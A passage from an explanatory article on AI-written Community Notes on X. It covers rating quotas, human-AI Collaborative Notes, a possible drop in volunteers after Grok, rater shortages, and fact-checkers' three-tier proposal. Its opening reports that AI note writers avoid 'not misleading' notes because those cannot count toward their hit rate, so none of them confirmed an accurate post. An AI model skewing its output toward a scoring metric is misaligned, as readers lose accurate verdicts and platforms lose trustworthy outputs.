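The quota gives AI writers a further reason to avoid "not misleading" notes, because these can never reach helpful status and so can only lower the hit rate. X's developer documentation allows software to submit notes with that label. Yet all 31,464 AI notes in R Street Institute's data called the post misleading, so none of them confirmed an accurate post for a reader who doubted it.

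### When people help with the writing

Since February 2026, X has also tried giving people more influence over the text. In Collaborative Notes, an experienced contributor flags a post, a model drafts a note, and other contributors rate the draft and suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes. Revision generally made the notes more helpful, and the model adopted 37.7 percent of suggestions that criticised a source.

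Even so, only 1.8 percent of the collaborative notes were rated helpful, compared with 14.1 percent of notes written by AI alone and 9.0 percent of those written by people alone. The main problem seems to be a shortage of raters. The median collaborative note had five raters, too few for most notes to be displayed, and only 40.9 percent of those who rated a first version returned to rate the second. Most were experienced raters with strong political leanings. The posts may also have been harder cases, since 76.5 percent of them had no other kind of note.

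### Are the volunteers leaving?

All these arrangements depend on unpaid raters. A working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, which Indicator reported on in early 2026, used the three months before Grok joined X's reply threads to project how Community Notes would have developed without Grok. In the three months after Grok joined, requests for notes, active contributors, notes written and ratings all fell significantly.

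The obvious explanation for the decline is that people see less reason to request or write a note when they can get an answer from Grok within a minute. Renault and colleagues also saw a substantial drop in proposed notes and suspected that chatbots were replacing them, but they had no evidence of cause. Three months of data is a weak basis for a projection, and the data would look the same if the decline had another cause.

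Bobek and colleagues found little overlap between posts people asked Grok about and posts that received notes, which suggests Grok often answers where volunteers would not have written a note. R Street Institute found that people kept writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month from September 2025 to March 2026, while AI-written notes grew from 93 a month to a peak of 8,109.

These findings can all be right, because Zhou and Hou studied the chatbot's effect in spring 2025, while R Street's data begin after any initial decline. The R Street data show that AI note writers did not drive out human ones over the following winter. But they end before AI contributors accounted for half of all visible notes, so they can't show what happens at that scale.

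Losing raters would do more damage than losing writers, because models can replace only the writers. In June 2026, 54 percent of the notes in the queue had fewer than ten ratings. AI notes do use volunteers' time more efficiently. In R Street's data, they received about 304 ratings for each note displayed, compared with 908 for human notes.

### The fact-checkers' three tiers

Most of the professional fact-checkers whom Bozkurt and colleagues interviewed saw Community Notes as a complement to their own work. One called it "a good idea that has been badly implemented". They complained that notes come too slowly on divisive subjects and that nobody knows who writes or rates them.

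Bozkurt and colleagues developed a three-tier model from these interviews and published it in July 2026. In the first tier, users flag posts and an AI system sorts them. In the second, volunteers use AI help to write notes on simple, low-stakes claims. In the third, professional fact-checkers take complex or high-stakes claims, including those that volunteers pass up to them. An old photograph with a new caption would go to the second tier, and the councillor's crime figure, a week before a vote on police funding, would go to the third.

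The proposal makes somebody responsible for the hardest verdicts, which rating alone does not do. AI notes already rely on professional work, often citing sources such as Reuters, Snopes and PolitiFact. But the fact-checkers have an interest in the outcome, since the plan asks platforms to support them financially after Meta stopped paying for checks in the United States. Most of the interviews also took place before the first AI note writer started work.

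Nobody has tried the whole system. The sorting may be its weakest point, because a model that misclassifies a consequential claim as routine would send it to volunteers instead of the professionals best able to check it. Volunteers could refer some of those claims to professionals, but only if they recognised the mistake. A platform could measure how often the model makes this mistake by sending professionals a random sample of the posts it assigned to volunteers.
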